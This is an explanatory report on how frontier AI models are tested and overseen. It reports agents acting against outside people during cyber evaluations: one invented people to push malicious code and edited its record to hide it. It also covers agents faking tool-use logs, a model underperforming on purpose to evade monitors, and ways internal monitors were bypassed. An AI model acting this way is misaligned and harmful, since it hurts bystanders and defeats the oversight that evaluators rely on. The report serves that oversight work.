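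Question sets can also underestimate how much a model helps people. In the laboratory, the models helped most with growing cells, a routine procedure for which they could give step-by-step instructions. In that task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But when the models recommended DNA fragments, they often gave wrong sequences. A question set about DNA sequences might therefore make a model look weak and miss its usefulness in guiding people through procedures.

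The trial's result is reassuring but leaves room for danger, because too few people finished for the trial to measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had well under a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval, 0.74 to 2.62, still includes no effect.

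The result will also go out of date quickly, because newer models may give better instructions and people are getting better at using them. An attacker could spend longer than eight weeks.

In 2024 the AI Security Institute planned to use human studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, then track that level with automated tests that need fewer resources. The plan makes sense because nobody can run an eight-week trial before every release. But evaluators would have set the alarm level much lower if they had based it on Zhang and colleagues' study than on Hong and colleagues'. The institute said it needed to validate its substitute tasks with experts and clear evidence. For biology, that means comparing question scores with what people manage to do in a laboratory, and repeating the comparison as models change.

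### What zero failures can show

Some dangerous behaviour may simply be too rare for the test to catch. To find the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians take the formula for *n* failed attempts given earlier, (1 − *p*)^*n*, with *p* now the chance of misbehaviour on each run. They set it equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
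3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. Zero failures in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would get through 100 runs cleanly about once in 20 tests. (The Wilson interval described earlier gives a slightly higher limit, 3.7%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures this would allow in a million similar uses |
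|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If UK AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios counted as 297 independent runs, the limit would be about 1%. An institute can afford tens of thousands of runs for short conversations, but usually not for long agent tasks. UK AISI paid $85 a run on one of its cyber ranges, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost about $2.6 million.

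The limit also rises if the evaluators miss some failures. If the reviewing model catches only 60% of them, zero detections in 100 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/(100 × 0.6), or 5%. UK AISI was able to check its cheating monitor against real examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. Souly and colleagues reviewed by hand a sample of the cases their monitor flagged, and all were false alarms. They had no confirmed case of sabotage to test the monitor on, so they couldn't measure how often it would miss real sabotage.

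The rule also works only if the test runs resemble real use. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their simulated workplaces, then changed the workplaces until some appeared. The early results were accurate for those versions, but a thousand more runs of them would have tightened the limit on the rate of misbehaviour without revealing the misbehaviour that appeared in a different set-up.

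Searching for a set-up that produces bad behaviour creates the opposite bias. Suppose a researcher tries many versions of a scenario, keeps the one in which the model misbehaved most, and then removes one feature, such as the threat to replace the model. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because some of the misbehaviour that led the researcher to pick that version was due to chance. To limit this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

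Even so, they can show which conditions make misbehaviour more likely, but not how often it happens in real use. Estimating that would require drawing test situations from real use, as UK AISI did on a small scale with its own staff's Claude Code records. Developers hold far more such records than any institute does.

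## What risks does the testing itself create?

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by giving the agent what a real attacker would have, but this also makes it more dangerous. An agent with a leading model, working tools and no filters shows the worst case better than a restricted one. It can also do more damage if it goes beyond its task, because the evaluators have switched off the protections that would stop it in the version customers use. Hacking tests can run for more than a day, so staff can't easily follow every step. In 2026, agents under test at UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI acted against uninvolved outsiders.

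### UK AISI's incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, using virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. Both choices were common practice among evaluators.

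According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took actions against real people and organisations on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, which nobody had asked them to do. The institute counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

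Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The other five models had no incidents, but this is also weak evidence of how they would behave, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of bounds in a fifth of its runs would have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without doing so.

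In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

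On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. The agents had used access that it gave them, and hadn't broken out of their virtual machines or attacked the institute's other systems.

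UK AISI attributed the behaviour in part to the difficulty of the task and to a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or not to use the internet for anything beyond the task, because the institute hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed telling. The institute's later simulation with GPT-6 Astra suggests that such an instruction might not have been enough. The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

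UK AISI stressed that the public can't buy these models in the configurations it tested. That is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the classifiers in its public counterpart, Fable 5. Some customers may therefore be using Mythos 5 in a configuration fairly close to the one the institute tested.

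### The breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking evaluations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. That month, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated on site and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

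The agents reached the internet in a different way each time, so no single precaution would have covered all three cases. UK AISI allowed the access, Anthropic's evaluation partner connected the agents by mistake, and OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in an environment that should have isolated them.

Evaluators can also miss such incidents for a long time. Anthropic had found its first three by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. In August, while collecting material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic (2026) then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity. UK AISI has also been checking its old tests and had scanned around 40,000 records by early August.

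Counts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation vary. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga wrote that four developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October. He counted over 80 himself, and thought about half of the incidents had reached an outside party. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, and the larger number depends on what he chose to count.

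The testing conditions contributed to the breaches. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three breaches it disclosed in July, and it believes none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

### The pause and the restart

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and spent about two months on security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made the three changes it had promised in August and could resume most of its evaluations:

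- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and the cyber ranges have finer controls on what an agent can reach. The institute already used such controls in all its other evaluations.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design.** Staff assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended route to a solution works.

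GPT-6 Astra came out during the pause, and UK AISI didn't publish the model's results on its hardest range until December. The pause may have contributed to the delay.

The institute called the changes a first phase and resumed most but not all of its testing. In August it said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. On 23 October UK AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The new controls will also have to keep up with the models, since the old ones had seemed adequate until the models improved.

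Anthropic's experience suggests that a monitor's design matters a great deal. The company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that by 31 August it had resumed them with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the earlier breaches, the live ones reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case and treated as true the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

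Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Developers had already cited security as a reason to restrict evaluators' access, and an incident at a government institute strengthens their case.

### The October practices

On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence body) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. The practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of secure testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CISA said they particularly concern unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

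The agencies' main new term is "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). According to the National Law Review (2026), such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

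UK AISI's case seems to count as an incident even though the maintainer refused the code, because the definition depends on what the agent did, not on the harm that followed. The definition also covers implicit limits, so the case would count even though nobody had explicitly forbidden the behaviour.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an outsider hijacks an agent with planted text, the agent's actions therefore count as instructed. The Mitiga co-founder objected in TechRadar that this leaves out cases that matter to victims. The exclusion does help investigators separate a model that departed from its task on its own from one that someone manipulated, which is useful because the two need different repairs. But investigators may not know which kind they have until they have finished investigating. In UK AISI's case, some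 agents used instructions that another agent had left in public, and it is unclear from the definition, as summarised, whether that agent counts as an adversary.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents the least access they need, through a strict list of permitted sites; assume they will find any misconfiguration; start only if senior leaders accept the risk |
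| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor the model, its scaffold, the machine and the network; keep agents away from the logs; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents; preserve the evidence; have people check the key facts |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from clean copies; replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
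| Report | 8 to 10 | Tell affected outsiders, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

AI systems are useful for attacking a test environment's controls to find weaknesses, but an agent that finds one might exploit it, which is the problem the practices address. The agencies therefore advise operators to use AI this way only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA.

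Voluntary practices are probably weakest on reporting, because an organisation that reports an incident risks embarrassment and legal trouble. UK AISI published its account about a week after discovering the problem. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, according to TechRadar. The practices ask organisations to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, but only in addition to what the law already requires. The lawyers who summarised the practices for The National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits.

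NIST also plans to update its general guidance on computer incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, because a technically secure AI system can still cause harm.

### What a sealed test leaves out

Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the incidents at UK AISI and Anthropic, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents got out of an environment that should have been closed. Evaluators therefore also need to know whether their isolation works. In March 2026, UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of a contained environment.

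Capability tests probably lose only a modest amount of scientific value when they are sealed off from the internet. An institute can build the whole target network itself and supply local copies of the tools an agent would normally download. The agent would still lack what a real attacker can look up online, such as a flaw published that morning. UK AISI says it wants to keep the realism these tests need while constraining the agents.

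The drawback is greater for tests of propensity, where the model's beliefs about its surroundings affect the result. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and the model encountered one only by accident. Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully roughly 30% of the time.

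The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. During the real breach, Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real. A sealed test can't distinguish a sincere belief that the surroundings are simulated from a convenient one, because the surroundings are simulated.

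Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defended the July test, telling The Indian Express that finding new behaviour like this was exactly what the institute was for. The institute did learn something that a sealed test might have missed, which gives his defence some support. But the project maintainer and the other people the agents approached had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and one of them had to stop the attack.

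Evaluators can recover some of the lost realism by replaying records of real incidents. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, although it acknowledged more often that it might cause harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has published the record of that run so other researchers can build on the analysis.

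## What do tests before release leave out, and can evaluators inside the company cover it?

A pre-deployment test examines one version of a model, in one set-up, over a few days or weeks. The developer's staff and their AI agents often start using that model, or earlier versions of it, well before the testers arrive. The product also keeps changing after launch.

### Use inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test timed to a release would have come too late to warn of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were running in an internal OpenAI evaluation. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems. Charnock and colleagues cite a similar report from August about a Meta model that reached the internet through a badly configured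 test environment and compromised another company's systems.

Agents inside a company may run with fewer restrictions than customers' agents, and may be able to reach the model's weights, the code for safety tests and the systems that start training runs. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor or start a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR tested models that developers shared with it, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered its questionnaire about their internal use of AI. METR judged that internal agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. That judgement depends partly on a company's monitoring and permissions, which nobody can see by prompting a model.

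Warning signs can also appear during training and fade before it ends. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for outputs that score well, and it may learn to cheat the scoring. If the reward also depends on the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic found a technical error that had made rewards depend partly on written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. They also describe a reward-seeking model that Anthropic calls "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in it, but it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An institute running similar tests on a final version could easily have missed the problem.

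### Changes after release

Developers add tools to models. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which let a model operate a computer for its user, and CAISI reported security holes in the product that month. Developers also update models, and in May 2026 UK AISI reported better hacking results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than for the one it had tested first. Developers can also loosen or tighten a model's filters. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with stricter hacking safeguards, after UK AISI had tested a pre-release version.

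People get better at drawing abilities out of a model even when the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for finding attacks that work across many harmful requests. Every model already on sale had finished its pre-release tests before that technique was public.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of those conditions changes. For example, a finding about GPT-6.2 Astra might list the checkpoint, the tools and the filter settings. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated checks would continuously monitor the public product.

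### Testing more often

The simplest remedy is to test more versions. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Checkpoints are relatively easy to share, because evaluators can query them through the same kind of interface as a released model while training continues. Comparing several would show whether a worrying tendency rose during training and then disappeared. If it did, evaluators should be more suspicious of a clean final result.

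Some outside review already continues after release. METR reviews sections of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes. According to METR's list of its work, it published its review of a section of the February 2026 report in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These reviews are a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but they come too late to catch a fast-moving problem.

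More frequent testing through an interface still doesn't cover a developer's internal practices. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked through an interface and got written answers about OpenAI's internal practices, but it could not inspect the monitors those answers described. Embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company, are meant to fill this gap.

### METR at Anthropic, March 2026

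The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, by Charnock and colleagues' count, involved one person. METR (2026) sent a staff member, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems it uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. He found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company:

- The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that software reads from the machine it runs on, removed the label and made monitoring much less likely.
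- Because of a bug, the monitoring missed subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts to do part of its work.
- Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when their instructions warned them about the attack.

METR said the labelling flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that evaluators benefit from working inside the company. Some of the vulnerabilities have since been patched, and METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

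METR says Anthropic gave it substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available throughout. The gaps came mainly from the narrow scope. Rein examined only part of the monitoring, and METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises a flag. At that stage, software summarises the flagged activity and people review it. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated this stage and occasionally changes the filters there without checking how many real problems they now discard.

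That last stage matters because the success rates of the stages multiply. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, its monitors catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, and a person reviews 90% of those flags in time. The company would stop 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%, of harmful actions. Testing only the first two stages would give an estimate of 76%. Both figures hold only if harmful actions are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity. An agent that knew about the unmonitored 5% could do all its damage there, so a flaw like the environment variable is worse than its share of the traffic suggests.

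### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026

For the second assessment, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had at first agreed to two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and later invited them back twice. They used the extra visits to clarify questions and deal with limitations in earlier versions of their report.

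The investigators identified curiosity about how the program that scored their test worked as one of the agents' main motivations. They also found that agents had learned to fake the records of their own tool use, so the commands and outputs in a transcript no longer matched what the agent had done. Charnock and colleagues report that these techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. Another 10% or so of the agents' activity was missing because machines had restarted or runs had ended early.

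OpenAI later disclosed that the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running during these hacking evaluations. It had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored. Both statements could be true, since even a tiny unmonitored share could be the most dangerous part of the traffic.

The investigators could not query the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The transcripts OpenAI first supplied were too limited, so they asked for a fuller set. There were about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on the message boards the agents had used, far more than three people could read. To read all the entries in the six days, working eight hours a day, the three together would have had to get through more than two every second. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model use. Ryan Greenblatt, one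 of the three, complained that the agents' results left out important details and were frequently mistaken, too confident or hard to follow, Mother Jones reports.

In a third exercise in the autumn, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment. They too found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR. So at both companies, one or two outsiders found unknown vulnerabilities in the monitoring within three weeks. The monitors were probably still immature, and a larger team with more time would probably have found more.

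### The design that Charnock and colleagues propose

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a way to make these pilots a regular practice, starting with three subjects related to how companies use AI internally.

| Subject | What evaluators would examine | An example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | Whether monitors see the important activity, recognise harm and pass it to someone in time | Run harmful agent activity through the live system and see whether a person hears about it |
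| Security controls and permissions | Whether agents are confined and have only the access they need | Tell a capable model to break out of its isolated environment |
| Model alignment | Whether bad tendencies appear during training, and whether today's methods will work on stronger models | Test saved versions from across a training run; ask researchers which methods they expect to hold up in three, six and twelve months |

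As far as the paper's authors knew, nobody had yet tried the second kind of assessment from inside a company.

Evaluators would have the same access to systems, records and people as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They could then check these sources against each other. For example, they might read in a written policy that staff review every flag, then learn from the logs or an engineer that staff don't. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request.

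The proposal differs from the pilots mainly in having evaluators stay at the company. A fixed visit may end before the evaluators understand the systems, and a company that chooses when to invite them may do so when it expects a good result. Evaluators who stay could follow a flaw until the company has fixed it and then test the repair. The arrangement is modeled on US practice, in which at least two government inspectors work at every nuclear power plant and bank examiners stay permanently at the largest banks. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may grow too sympathetic to it, so under the proposal colleagues who work elsewhere would review their findings.

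Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including recommendations that the company had not yet carried out. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any removal affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or an equivalent body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also say publicly which recommendations it planned to adopt.

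Better access won't solve every problem, because much monitoring depends on reading what a model writes as it reasons. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could evade monitors built to detect this. If this trend continues, evaluators could learn less from each transcript, even with access to every one in the company.

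### What worries developers

Evaluators who work in the company's building will hear and see more than it planned to show them. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting them to the systems they need, issuing company laptops and screening what they take away. Evaluators could also agree to wait before joining a competitor. The US already bars some senior bank examiners from accepting paid work with banks they supervised until a year after they leave. Under such a rule, evaluators might carry fewer secrets to a rival than employees, who can often move there directly.

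On-site work may be safer than remote testing, which requires sending login details and sensitive data outside the company. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Evaluators may uncover something that contradicts a company's public claims, and a court could order them to hand over their records. In 2020 a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites evaluators in may therefore create evidence against itself that a rival could avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators warn the company of any legal demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. But they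 accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would be worthless as assurance. They also mention clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such clauses would be a mistake in a permanent programme, because the public would mainly see the assessments that went well.

The last objection is that evaluators take up staff time, because security staff have to vet them and engineers have to explain their systems to them. Standard contracts would help, and the company would do much of the same work for any new employee. A missed flaw can lose the company far more time, as OpenAI found when the Hugging Face attack delayed its research. The shortage of evaluators is probably a bigger constraint. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it also tests models before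 release, and anyone it places inside a company is unavailable for that work.

### The pledges and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

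Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carries out narrower reviews at a lower level.

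Anthropic had also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's Faculty business, which worked with UK AISI on jailbreaks in 2023, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

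OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors:

| Assessor | Subject | Access and length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, another test of the monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
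| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire's researchers use its own tools; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's access is considerably less than Altman promised. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, which outsiders know least about, but its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee.

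Apollo may have substantive conversations only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI first. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

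Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and said the programme plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. That seems right. Goodfire's role looks to him like contract work, and it is hard to see it as an outside check when its main audience is the team running the training. Apollo's four questions, however, go further into training and internal use than pre-deployment tests do.

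Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the proposed design, but it may also be understaffed. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thought the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view, because the evaluators there had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

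Both programmes also focus mainly on the period before release. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they won't show whether a new tool or a looser filter has made a public product more dangerous. Someone still has to retest the product after each important change to find that out.

### Do government institutes have a part?

All the embedded evaluators named so far are private organisations, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have staff working inside a developer on similar terms. This is odd because the precedents, the inspectors who work at American nuclear plants and banks, are government employees with legal powers. An institute would bring knowledge of classified threats that METR lacks, and it doesn't sell anything to the companies.

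There are practical reasons for leaving the work to others. CAISI has around thirty people, so it could not keep six at each of several companies. A developer may also hesitate to give permanent access to the government that blocked two of Anthropic's models in 2026. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise and staff or act quickly enough.

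The institutes contribute from outside the companies. UK AISI's Control Red Team attacks companies' internal monitors, and the institute worked with OpenAI on the tests of how well Astra controls its written reasoning. California also gets some information by law, but in summaries that the companies write themselves. Developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

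Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's own procedures fail. The institutes would be the obvious choice, because few other officials could judge a technical finding about a model's training. Transluce describes a procedure for disagreements at OpenAI that goes from a contact person to the executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but not to a government body.

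## Who decides which evaluators get access and what they may publish?

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the company released it on 3 September 2026. The institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier. Over the next six weeks, the two governments argued over which models the institute could test, with the developers caught between them.

### Britain's access in autumn 2026

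The Financial Times was the first to report that Anthropic had not given the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That is probably too strong, because a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute couldn't get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that it was a first for Anthropic.

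Anthropic did not explain its decision. According to a Greek news report, Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, it said at the launch that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners. UK AISI could test Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, as any customer could, but not Mythos 5.1, which lets vetted researchers do the cyber and biology work that Fable blocks. eWeek pointed out that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations.

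On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

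On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Some of this is on the record and some rests on people the newspapers did not name:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, both said so |
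| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Two unnamed sources told Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
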